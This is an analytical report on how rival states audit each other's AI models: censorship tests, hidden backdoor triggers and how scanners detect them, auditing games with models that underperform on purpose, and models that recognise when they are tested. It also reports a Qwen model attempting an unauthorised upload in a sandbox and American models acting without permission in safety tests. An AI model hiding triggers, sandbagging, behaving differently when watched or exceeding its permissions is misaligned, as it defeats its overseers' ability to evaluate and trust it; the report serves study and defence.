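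Estonia's foreign intelligence service also saw signs of a deliberate political line. Its February 2026 report included tests of DeepSeek, according to UnderReported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*. When asked about Russian atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, the model added unprompted that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue", StopFake reports.

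These tests can show that a developer trained a model to avoid certain subjects, but not why. Officials may have demanded particular answers, or the company may have guessed what they wanted and gone further than it had to. The scores do not separate these causes from each other or from the effect of the training text.

### American models and American rules

Most of these audits measure distance from American models, so they can't detect a slant that American models share. Naseh and colleagues dropped every question that one of three American models flagged as harmful. CAISI's list of talking points covered only the Chinese Communist Party. A Chinese institute could use the same method with a list of Washington's positions, and American models would probably score well above zero.

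Audits of behaviour more relevant to war and peace have found smaller differences between Chinese and American models. Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan, in *Hawkish AI?*, tested DeepSeek's model on more than 400 international crises and compared its choices with those of other models. It was prone to escalation, but so were Google's Gemini and one of Meta's Llama models. A model that follows the Party line on Taiwan is not necessarily more warlike than its American rivals.

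American models can also reflect their owners' interests. Uren mentions that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, gave answers insisting that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. One embarrassing episode is weaker evidence than a systematic audit, but it raises the same worry about what else an owner's preferences might affect.

The US government now has its own political standard for AI. An executive order Donald Trump signed in July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", told agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It defined neutrality partly as not favouring "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. The order covers only what the government buys, whereas the Chinese measures cover every public service, and it does not forbid criticism of the government. But it gives companies that want federal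 contracts a reason to adjust their models' political answers, and officials have to decide what counts as neutral.

Chinese auditors could look for the effects by asking American models matched questions before and after an update. With hosted access alone, they could not tell a change in the model from a change in the filters or in the company's hidden instructions. They could run the full set of tests only on American models with published weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

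## Hidden behaviour that testing may miss

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, could be any phrase, not only a politically sensitive one that auditors might guess, and it could cause anything from a rude reply to insecure code. The House Homeland Security Committee warned in November that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Most research on the problem uses models in which researchers have planted triggers themselves, so they can check whether a detection method gets the right answer.

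### Why weights are hard to read

A reviewer can search an ordinary program for a line that amounts to "if the user types this password, open the door", but a model's weights contain no such line. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes the code that runs a model, which security software can scan for malicious instructions, from the weights, which are "large tables of numbers". A tester might see that one weight is 0.0172 and the next is −0.0049, but neither number means anything by itself. Training spreads a rule over many weights, and each of those weights also affects many other answers. A tester generally has to run the model on a sentence to learn how it responds to that sentence.

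Researchers can trace some behaviours to patterns in a model's internal activity, but they usually need examples of the behaviour first. Cyberey and Evans could locate the pattern behind DeepSeek's censorship because they had prompts that set it off, which someone looking for an unknown trigger would not have.

### Random prompts and rare phrases

A model typically recognises tens of thousands of tokens. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a tester can try 1,000 triggers a second, a full search takes this long:

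| Length of the trigger | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 50 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 29 days |
| 3 tokens | 125 trillion | About 4,000 years |
| 5 tokens | About 3 × 10²³ | About 10 trillion years |

Testers normally use realistic prompts instead of random tokens, but this helps only if the trigger appears in realistic prompts. Suppose one realistic prompt in 10 million contains it. A test with 100,000 prompts would have a 1% chance of including the trigger, and a tester would need about 30 million prompts for a 95% chance. The tester would also have to notice one strange answer among millions.

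Retraining the model to behave well may not remove a trigger either. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove one, and training against adversarial prompts made the trigger harder to detect.

Triggers are often less exact than the people who planted them intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to respond to a five-token trigger, then tried random parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. A tester may therefore only need to find something close to the trigger.

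### Scanning open-weight models

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It relies on the tendency of models to memorise the training examples that planted the trigger.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. The output often includes pieces of the training examples.
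2. It picks out strings that keep recurring in this output.
3. It adds each string to some ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the question, its answer becomes unusually predictable, and the answer differs from its usual one.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious strings and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

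The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that had learned to give one fixed reply to a trigger, and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13. The largest model in the trial had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many.

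Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly tested triggers that were fixed phrases. They warn that a trigger can instead depend on context, and that an attacker could use further training to make a trigger harder to find. Microsoft advises against treating the scanner as "a silver bullet". *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger.

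In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested detection methods more broadly, on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the tester had the weights and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. The simplest method worked best. It tried about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, and ranked them by how often the misbehaviour followed. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to search for prompts never found the trigger.

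A real tester would do worse, because Hughes and colleagues included the trigger in the list of candidates and inserted each candidate in the right part of the prompt. Some of the failures matter little, since the trigger hardly worked in those models. In other cases, almost any word could make the model misbehave. On one model, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every trigger, but that a model so easy to manipulate is itself suspicious.

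Some triggers can be found without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a calculation on the weights that identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary cases, using two models with a few hundred million parameters each. But it failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had prepared for it. A state-backed developer would presumably study every published scanner before planting a trigger, so scanners, like test questions, work best when they are secret.

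### A contest with very large models

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find triggers it had planted in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants got the complete weights, an online service that returned the models' answers and internal activity, and a small warm-up model.

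About 15 people solved the warm-up, and three fully solved the first large model. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another entrant, tushard, reports from the firm's own account that nobody fully solved the other two. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, though the model often responded to any mention of pi. The trigger for the first large model was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical puzzle in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. A tester worried about sabotage would probably not have thought to try it.

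False leads were also a problem. On one programming task, tushard found that the first large model stopped protecting stored passwords when told the current year was 2025, but not when told it was 2026. This looked much like a planted trigger, but it was not the one Jane Street had planted. CrowdStrike's finding about R1 and Tibet is hard to interpret for the same reason, because large models have many odd sensitivities that nobody intended.

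The contest entrants were mostly individuals, who found it hard to run such large models. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, by one entrant, reports solving some of the models by studying the weights after prompting had failed. An intelligence agency with a large computing budget would probably do better, but it would not know in advance that there was anything to find.

### What the 2022 theorem proves

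Better scanners cannot solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The classifier passes every accuracy test, but the company can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can alter any classifier so that a tester who can only submit inputs and see outputs has practically no chance of finding even one input on which the altered version and the original differ. The proof relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce.

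The second result covers a tester who has everything, including the weights and the training data. Let *D* be any test that runs in a reasonable time and declares a model either backdoored or clean. The difference

|P(*D* accuses a backdoored model) − P(*D* accuses a clean model)|

is then too small to matter. If a test wrongly accuses 5% of clean models, it catches only about 5% of backdoored ones.

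Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time, as much of modern cryptography does. The second result also assumes that a dishonest trainer controls the random numbers used, and it holds only for two simple kinds of training, one of which produces a network with a single hidden layer. Language models have many layers and go through several stages of training, so the second result doesn't show that anyone can hide a trigger in one from a tester with the weights, or that scanning is pointless. It does rule out a general test that could certify, for every possible model, whether the weights are free of triggers.

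*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more hopeful result about the triggers that researchers have studied most in language models. These enter a model only through the labels on its training examples, which show how it should respond to each one. Because this training teaches the model which inputs are triggers, a tester with as many labelled examples as the attacker needed can repeat it and recover the rule. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters found no exception.

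However, the weights do not supply examples of inputs that set off the trigger. Testers would have to get these from adversarial testing or from studying an attack that had already happened, so Kaneko's result is more useful after an incident than before one. It also does not cover triggers that someone writes directly into the weights or introduces through the randomness of training. A developer controls both the weights and the randomness, so a government cannot assume that a rival would use a trigger the result covers.

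### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another team has to find it without knowing what it is. According to *AuditBench*, three of four teams in a game Anthropic ran in 2025 found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers.

The UK AI Security Institute's game with underperforming models was harder and closer to the problem between rival states, since one team played a developer trying to fool its evaluators. Taylor and colleagues gave the testers five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. The other three did not hide any ability but had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives. In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours to question the models and study their internal activity. They judged only one model correctly, because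 they wrongly flagged all three that hid nothing and missed one of the two that were hiding ability. In the second phase, they could also train the models and had another 80 person-hours, but they still did slightly worse than chance.

A single worked example restored the hidden ability only if it came from the test on which the model was underperforming. A government worried about viruses therefore has to train the model on biology tasks. This approach helps much less against a trigger that switches on misbehaviour, because the government may not know which misbehaviour to look for.

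*AuditBench* tested an AI agent on 56 models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, including a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best tool. On the hardest group of models, its average across all the tools was 22.2%. The scoring was generous, because the agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment does not show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

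One group of models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers. Ordinary questioning rarely revealed this, and none of the tools that examined the models' internal activity helped. With some of these models, the agent found the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 attempts by making them write the user's side of the conversation. The models invented users who worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed.

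### Models that recognise tests

Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on a model's awareness of its situation rather than particular words. For example, a model might behave well whenever its input looks like a test. A model can also pick up this behaviour during ordinary training, without anyone planting it.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families and found that some open models, like the leading closed ones, show awareness of tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six open-weight models with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters. In all six, this activity differed between tests and ordinary use at some stage of the calculation.

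These findings mean that good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks. They do not show that every test score is misleading, because a model may register this difference without mentioning it or acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* argues that safety claims can mislead unless testers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

Testers with the weights can check whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its score. The same work found that the internal signs of awareness survived when researchers reworded the prompts, and that they could be changed by steering, the technique Cyberey and Evans used on censorship. A government could run a safety test twice, once normally and once with those signs suppressed. If the model behaved much worse the second time, the first score was probably too favourable. But steering can itself distort answers, as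 it did on Taiwan, so a difference would be a reason to investigate further, not proof of deception.

### Testers with only hosted access

Chinese testers of the best American models cannot use most of these methods. Microsoft's scanner does not work on models available only through an API. Without the weights, testers cannot suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, and they can train it to bring out hidden abilities only if the provider allows it. Even some methods that do not look inside the model, such as making it write the user's side of a conversation, need more control over the input than hosted services usually give.

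The provider of a hosted service could also hide behaviour outside the model, by planting a trigger in the surrounding software or treating certain accounts differently. Studying the model itself would not reveal this. American testers avoid this problem when they run a Chinese model on their own machines.

The weights are also useful if something goes wrong later. If a Chinese open model sabotaged an American company's software, investigators could rerun it on the same input, look for the cause and collect examples for Kaneko's method. A Chinese company could not count on doing this with a hosted American model.

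## What a release leaves out

Even testers who found every ability and every hidden trigger in a published model would learn only about that model. Its developer may have a better one that it sells as a service or has not released at all, and the armed forces may have an adapted version. The weights also show little about how the developer made the model.

A published model shows the minimum its developer can do. Moonshot, for example, could not have published Kimi K3 without having a model that good. But as with the Soviet missiles, knowing the minimum does little to reassure officials who think a rival is hiding something.

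### Models that outsiders cannot download

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, does not release the weights of its main models. Its Doubao assistant had passed 100 million daily users by the end of 2025, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews. The Seed 2.1 models behind it came out in June 2026, and Yang (2026) reports that people can use them only through ByteDance's apps and cloud API. In August the company was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, nearly twice the size of Kimi K3. Its managers were also considering capital spending of $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027, according to a Bloomberg report that Deng and Zhang (2026) cite.

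Foreign testers can query Doubao but cannot inspect its weights. Zhu Wenjia, one of the managers of ByteDance's AI research group, admitted on 3 December that the company was still clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that wanted to avoid Washington's attention might say the same thing, although people tend to believe an admission of weakness more readily than a boast. Testers can use ByteDance's published research models, such as Ouro, released in 2025, to estimate the least the company can do, but they can infer very little about Doubao from an experimental model.

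Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max but not those of its successor, Qwen4-Max, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model released on 16 November (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). In early December, it released the weights of a much smaller Qwen4 model, Qwen4-35B-A3B. Alibaba says it removed data from Qwen4-Max's training that would have made the model better at cyberattacks. Outsiders can test through the API whether the model is bad at attacks. But without the weights, they cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter, and they cannot retrain the model to see how easily the skill comes back.

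Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said in October that one of Alibaba's open models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. Anyone with the weights can repeat that test and dispute the result. The same test would mean little for Qwen4-Max, because its users already send everything they type to Alibaba.

Companies in both countries also have models that no outsider has used. Foreign governments know about some of them only because the companies chose to mention them. Liu (2026), for example, reports that OpenAI said it had paused training an internal model to meet its own safety standards, and that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January.

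### Unequal access

Access to the other side's AI is lopsided:

| Kind of model | American government testers | Chinese testers |
|---|---|---|
| Published Chinese models, such as Kimi K3 | Full weights | Full weights |
| Closed Chinese models, such as Doubao and Qwen4-Max | Hosted access | Hosted access, and officials can probably demand more |
| Leading closed American models | Hosted access, with the outer filters off by agreement | Hosted access at most |
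| Smaller published American models, such as gpt-oss | Full weights | Full weights |
| Unreleased American models | Tests by agreement with some companies | None |
| Unreleased Chinese models | None | Unknown |

Some Chinese testers do not even have hosted access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that the company offers no commercial access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Resellers get around this ban with networks of false accounts, one of which ran more than 20,000 at once. A Chinese institute could buy access from a reseller, but it would break Anthropic's terms and could not be sure the reseller was passing its questions to the real model.

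The outer filters also matter in cybersecurity. The American and British institutes can test with these filters off, but the filters on the public versions make the underlying cyber abilities nearly impossible to reach, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A Chinese tester who used only the public version would therefore set the minimum estimate of American cyber ability far too low.

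Published reports fill some of this gap. In August the British institute reported that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had acted against real people or organisations without permission 19 times during safety tests, according to a Nikkei Asia article that KrASIA republished. Chinese officials have some reason to believe this, since Britain is an American ally and the finding embarrassed American companies. American companies also publish smaller models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Meta's Muse Glimmer, both released in August, but neither shows what the best American models can do.

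This imbalance weakens the case for open weights as a source of trust between the two countries. American officials can still learn from Kimi K3, regardless of what Anthropic does. But Chinese officials have little reason to feel reassured by a practice that shows them mostly Chinese models, and they may wonder why their companies should continue it.

### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

A developer that publishes some models and holds back others gives its rivals a biased sample. DeepSeek's risk policy, published on 3 December, sets rules for choosing which models to publish. Its four areas of risk are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation (such as deceiving people on a large scale) and loss of control (such as a model copying or improving itself without permission).

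For each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. It then places the model in one of three tiers:

| Tier | The model's standing in that area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but weaker than the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model is to the policy's red lines, strict safeguards, and the ethics committee's approval |
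| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | The same kind of analysis, showing a documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

Cheng (2026) adds that at L2 the company gives priority to safeguards that still work after release and considers releasing the model in stages.

According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the tiers apply to each area separately, not to a model's overall ranking. If DeepSeek built a model that trailed American models at mathematics, writing and biology but equaled them at hacking, it would be L3 for cyberattacks, and the company could not publish it without showing a safety margin. A model that led the world in mathematics but was weak in all four areas would be L1, and DeepSeek could publish it under the normal procedure.

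Online service and published weights need separate approvals. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek could therefore get a model approved for its website and API without publishing the weights. Foreign testers would then have access to a hosted version with its filters on.

This is a careful policy, and most people who worry about misuse would want other companies to copy it. But it could hide the DeepSeek models that a rival most wants to check. Suppose three DeepSeek models score 30%, 60% and 80% on a hacking test where the leading closed models score 76%. If DeepSeek publishes the first two and holds back the third, foreign testers who rely on weights will think its best model scores 60%. That score is still a correct floor for DeepSeek's abilities, but the policy keeps the floor below the leading closed models unless the committee finds a safety margin.

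DeepSeek's published models have trailed the American leaders so far, so the L3 rule may not affect many releases yet. It will matter more if the company catches up. The thresholds also depend on what other companies release. If Moonshot publishes a stronger model, a DeepSeek model may move from L2 to L1 without any change to it. A reasonable argument for this is that publishing a weaker model adds little danger when a stronger one is already public. But it also lets the least cautious company partly decide what a cautious one may release. China's export catalogue could block some releases even if the company's committee approves them.

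DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, partly because outsiders can inspect a model and verify how it behaves. The Chinese government's main texts leave out this transparency argument. The company also promises a model card, a short public description, with every general-purpose model it releases. Cheng writes that each card will summarise the test results, including any from outside testers, and give the reasons for the release decision. A rival might learn something from the card about a model whose weights DeepSeek withheld, especially if the company pays for more outside studies like Concordia AI's.

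However, DeepSeek applies these rules to itself. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's departments, including management, safety, legal and product teams, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also keeps the teams that test models independent of those that release them. Liu doubts whether companies will keep rules they set for themselves when safety conflicts with profit. Since DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analyses, foreigners would have no good way to find out whether it had kept its rules.

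Rivals also learn little from a decision to withhold weights. If DeepSeek offers a model online without publishing its weights, the committee may have found it dangerous, or the company may want to sell access, as Alibaba does.

### Training data and computing power

Weights do not show how a model was made, and KrASIA reports that the leading Chinese open models all come without their training data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's own technical report, describes more than 32 trillion tokens of text in broad categories such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents. It does not list the sources, so outsiders cannot tell whether the text included, say, unpublished virology research.

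Developers can disclose much more. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another language model, reports about 12.5 trillion tokens of training data and names the public Nvidia collections that supplied roughly 70% of them. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes sharing training data and code as uncommon.

A rival may care even more about computing power, which affects how quickly a developer can build its next model. American limits on chip exports are supposed to slow China down, so both governments have an interest in how much computing a Chinese model took. A common estimate is

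training operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. When a model reads a token in training, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six in all.

*N* is often much smaller than the total number of parameters. Most large models now have a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small component, the router, chooses which groups of parameters, called experts, process each token. In Kimi K3, the router picks 16 of 896 experts, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model efficiently. If nearly all of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters are in the 896 experts, about 50 billion of those run for each token, plus the parameters outside the experts, which always run. Anyone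 with the weights can count the exact number.

They cannot count *D* from the weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, and this is what the estimate gives for three different amounts of text:

| Training text | Estimated training operations |
|---|---|
| 12.5 trillion tokens, as for Motif 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 33 trillion tokens, the figure DeepSeek reports | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 trillion tokens, a hypothetical larger amount | 2.9 × 10²⁵ |

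The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of eight, but the model file would look much the same in either case. DeepSeek's own figure narrows the range, but a developer with something to hide could report a false one.

The true total would not show how many chips the company has either. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for an Nvidia H100, the middle estimate could be reached in about 28 days on 10,000 chips or 140 days on 2,000.

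The formula also covers only the main training run. DeepSeek had to undo and repeat some of that work when training became unstable. It then trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions, and finally trained one model to imitate them all. Users download that final model, and its weights do not show how much computing the specialist models needed or how many experiments failed.

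A model's size is also a poor guide to its ability. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later DeepSeek model that uses at most 16 billion active parameters, a third as many as V4 Pro. Before the later stages of training, the two models perform about equally well in DeepSeek's own tests. The company attributes this partly to better selection of training data. A government that judged Chinese progress by counting parameters would have missed this improvement.

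Washington's dispute with Moonshot shows why these gaps matter. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in July that the company had acquired restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand to build Kimi K3, according to Quartz (2026). The model's weights would not show which machines produced them. Customs records, company accounts and intelligence might show whether the claim is true. A developer might eventually be able to prove cryptographically how it trained a model, but nobody has yet done this for a model of that size.

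### Disputes over distillation

Nor do weights show whose work a developer learned from. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of secretly using Claude's answers to train their own models:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |

The companies allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Kratsios renewed the accusation in July, when he said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model for Kimi K3. Fable had come out only the month before (Nusca, 2026).

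The evidence in these cases comes from the American side's service records. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and other request details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic published a summary rather than the records. The company competes with the accused firms and supports export controls, so Chinese officials will not take its word for it.

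In the denial that CSET translated, China's commerce ministry points to the very short time between the release of American and Chinese models, presumably to argue that Chinese companies had too little time to copy. That argument has some force for Fable, but less for older Claude models, which Chinese companies could have used for months. The ministry also says that American companies distil Chinese models. If so, they have little need for secret accounts, because anyone can distil a model openly from its published weights, and more thoroughly than by collecting its answers.

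Test results offer some indirect evidence of distillation. The Decoder suggests that it might explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on cyberattacks. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for cyberattacks, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain few good examples. This is plausible, but Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking skills or removed hacking material from the training data, as Alibaba says it did for Qwen4-Max.

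The answer would change what we can infer about China from a published model. If Kimi K3 owes much of its ability to Claude, tighter control of accounts might slow the next Chinese model. If Moonshot mostly did the work itself, American policy has had less effect than officials hoped. Anthropic argues that people unaware of the distillation wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that export controls have failed. A release shows how capable a model the company has, but not whether the company could build the next one alone, so the floor it sets doesn't help us choose between these views.

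Zhu gave similar reasons for ByteDance's decision against distillation. He called it the easiest way to produce a fairly strong model within a few months, but said that a team that relies on it does not learn why its methods work. He also expects distillation to become less useful as models' written reasoning gets harder to read. If he is right, distillation could for a while make some Chinese companies look stronger than they are, and ByteDance look weaker than it is.

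### Changes after release

A developer or user can also make a model more capable after testers have finished with it, sometimes with only instructions and computing power. For DeepSeek V4's maximum-effort mode, the company trained the model to reason at greater length and adds a paragraph telling it to be thorough. DeepSeek reports that the smaller V4 model does about as well as V4 Pro on reasoning tasks when it is allowed to reason for longer. A state with many chips can therefore get better work from the same weights than a tester with a small budget, and search tools or specialised software can improve the results further.

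Further training changes the model itself. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a project that retrained all the parameters of the DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend computers. DeepSeek released an updated V4 Pro in August, four months after CAISI tested the first version. KrASIA reported that in the company's own tests of agent tasks, the new version came close to the most advanced American models and sometimes beat them. CAISI's spring results are still a valid minimum estimate of DeepSeek's capabilities, but the company had raised that minimum by the end of summer.

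Testers can work out for themselves much of the missing information about improvements to a published model. They can download each new version, add the same tools, and train it further to see how much it gains. If a month of extra training on cyberattacks raises its score by ten points, for example, they can allow for at least that much improvement when they judge what a rival could do with the model.

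Military adaptations of a published model are harder to judge. Anthropic warns that foreign laboratories could put abilities copied from American models into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, but it gives no example of one doing so. An army could train a published model on its own records of radar signals, intercepted messages or past operations. American testers could try the same with similar data, but they would not have the Chinese army's records, and no company would describe the adapted model in a model card.

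The army might also start from a model that nobody has published, in which case intelligence agencies are the main source of information. If the agencies learn that a military system does use a published model, testers at least know what the army started with and can look for weaknesses that survived retraining.

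## What rivals infer from a release and how they have reacted

When a Chinese company publishes the weights of a strong model, American officials can draw conclusions about both capability and intent. If the model can break into servers, anyone who runs the weights can confirm that at least one Chinese developer can build such a model. Intent is what the developer and its government mean to do, including whether they would keep a promise about dangerous AI. Trust between rivals depends heavily on intent, but testing the model can't measure it, so officials have to infer it from the decision to publish.

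### Costly signals

Any government can say that it means well, including one that plans to cheat. Political scientists therefore look for costly signals, which are actions whose drawbacks would deter someone with other intentions. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders sink costs when they accept a loss up front, whatever happens next, for example by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they do something that will hurt them only if they later back down, such as making a public threat that voters would punish them for dropping. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. On average they do better by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

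*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of costly signal. The sender incurs installment costs later, whether or not anyone challenges it. It incurs reducible costs at once but can recover them by doing what it promised. If the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal made a commitment more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low.

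CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Its examples mostly concern testing and regulation, but each has a possible counterpart for open weights:

| Mechanism | CSET's example | Possible counterpart for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Public commitments to test AI models | A public promise to keep publishing, which foreign governments could hold against whoever broke it |
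| Sunk costs | Large investments in testing facilities | Giving up income or a technical lead for good |
| Installment costs | Long-term accounting for AI chips in data centres | An undertaking to let outsiders inspect future models |
| Reducible costs | Investments in models that are easier to interpret | Expensive safety work that pays off only if later releases are safe too |

An ordinary release looks most like a sunk cost because the developer cannot take the weights back, though it may earn more by publishing them than it gives up. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the customers Moonshot could not. Moonshot could still sell access, and under the licence,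 larger companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Just Security.

Quek's reducible costs are convincing because the sender gets its money back only by keeping its word. Moonshot earns money from Kimi K3 whether or not the Chinese government keeps any promise about AI, so these earnings do not make the release a reducible cost.

A release also comes from a company, while Washington mainly wants to know what Beijing intends. CSET warns that companies may understand costs differently from governments, and may have interests at odds with their own country's. One of its examples of a costly signal from an AI company is Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude. Anthropic waited until another company had released a similar model, and so gave up the advantage of being first.

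### Why a profitable release reveals little about intent

Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival is cooperative, meaning that it would keep an agreement on dangerous AI, and a 70% chance that it is opportunistic and would cheat. The rival then publishes a strong model. If publishing brings customers and influence, both types would probably do it. Say that a cooperative rival would publish 90% of the time and an opportunistic one 80%. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, puts the chance that the rival is cooperative at

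(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 33%.

The analyst has learned almost nothing about intent. The result depends on how much likelier one type is than the other to take the action, as two other cases show:

| What the rival does | Chance if cooperative | Chance if opportunistic | Analyst's belief that it is cooperative (30% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a model when publishing pays | 90% | 80% | 33% |
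| Withholds a model when publishing would pay | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Lets foreign inspectors test an unreleased model | 50% | 5% | 81% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. Inspections of unreleased models would be persuasive because a cheat has much more to lose from them than from releases. If publishing is normal, an analyst also learns more from a withheld model than from another release. So if Beijing's new export rules or a company's commercial plans ended the releases, Washington could lose more confidence than it had gained from them. That would be unfair to a company that withheld a model because it was dangerous, but the analyst could not easily tell that this was the reason.

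A long run of releases would not help much either. If the company decided once, for commercial reasons, to publish everything, ten releases are only one piece of evidence, and an analyst who treated them as ten separate pieces would wrongly raise the estimate to 58%. A state that expects to grow stronger also has a reason to look friendly until it does, whatever it plans to do afterwards.

### When states reveal their strength

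Capability is easier to signal, and governments have long experience of deciding when to do so. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states are more willing to reveal a secret military capability when others could duplicate it and the rival would struggle to counter it. Their earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), gives Cold War examples. In the 1960s the United States kept secret its ability to track Soviet missile submarines, because the Soviets could respond by making them quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Americans needed years to recover part of the ability. In 1983, by contrast, Washington revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence messages about a Korean airliner the Soviets had shot down. That ability was not unique, and changing the Soviet communications would have been slow and expensive.

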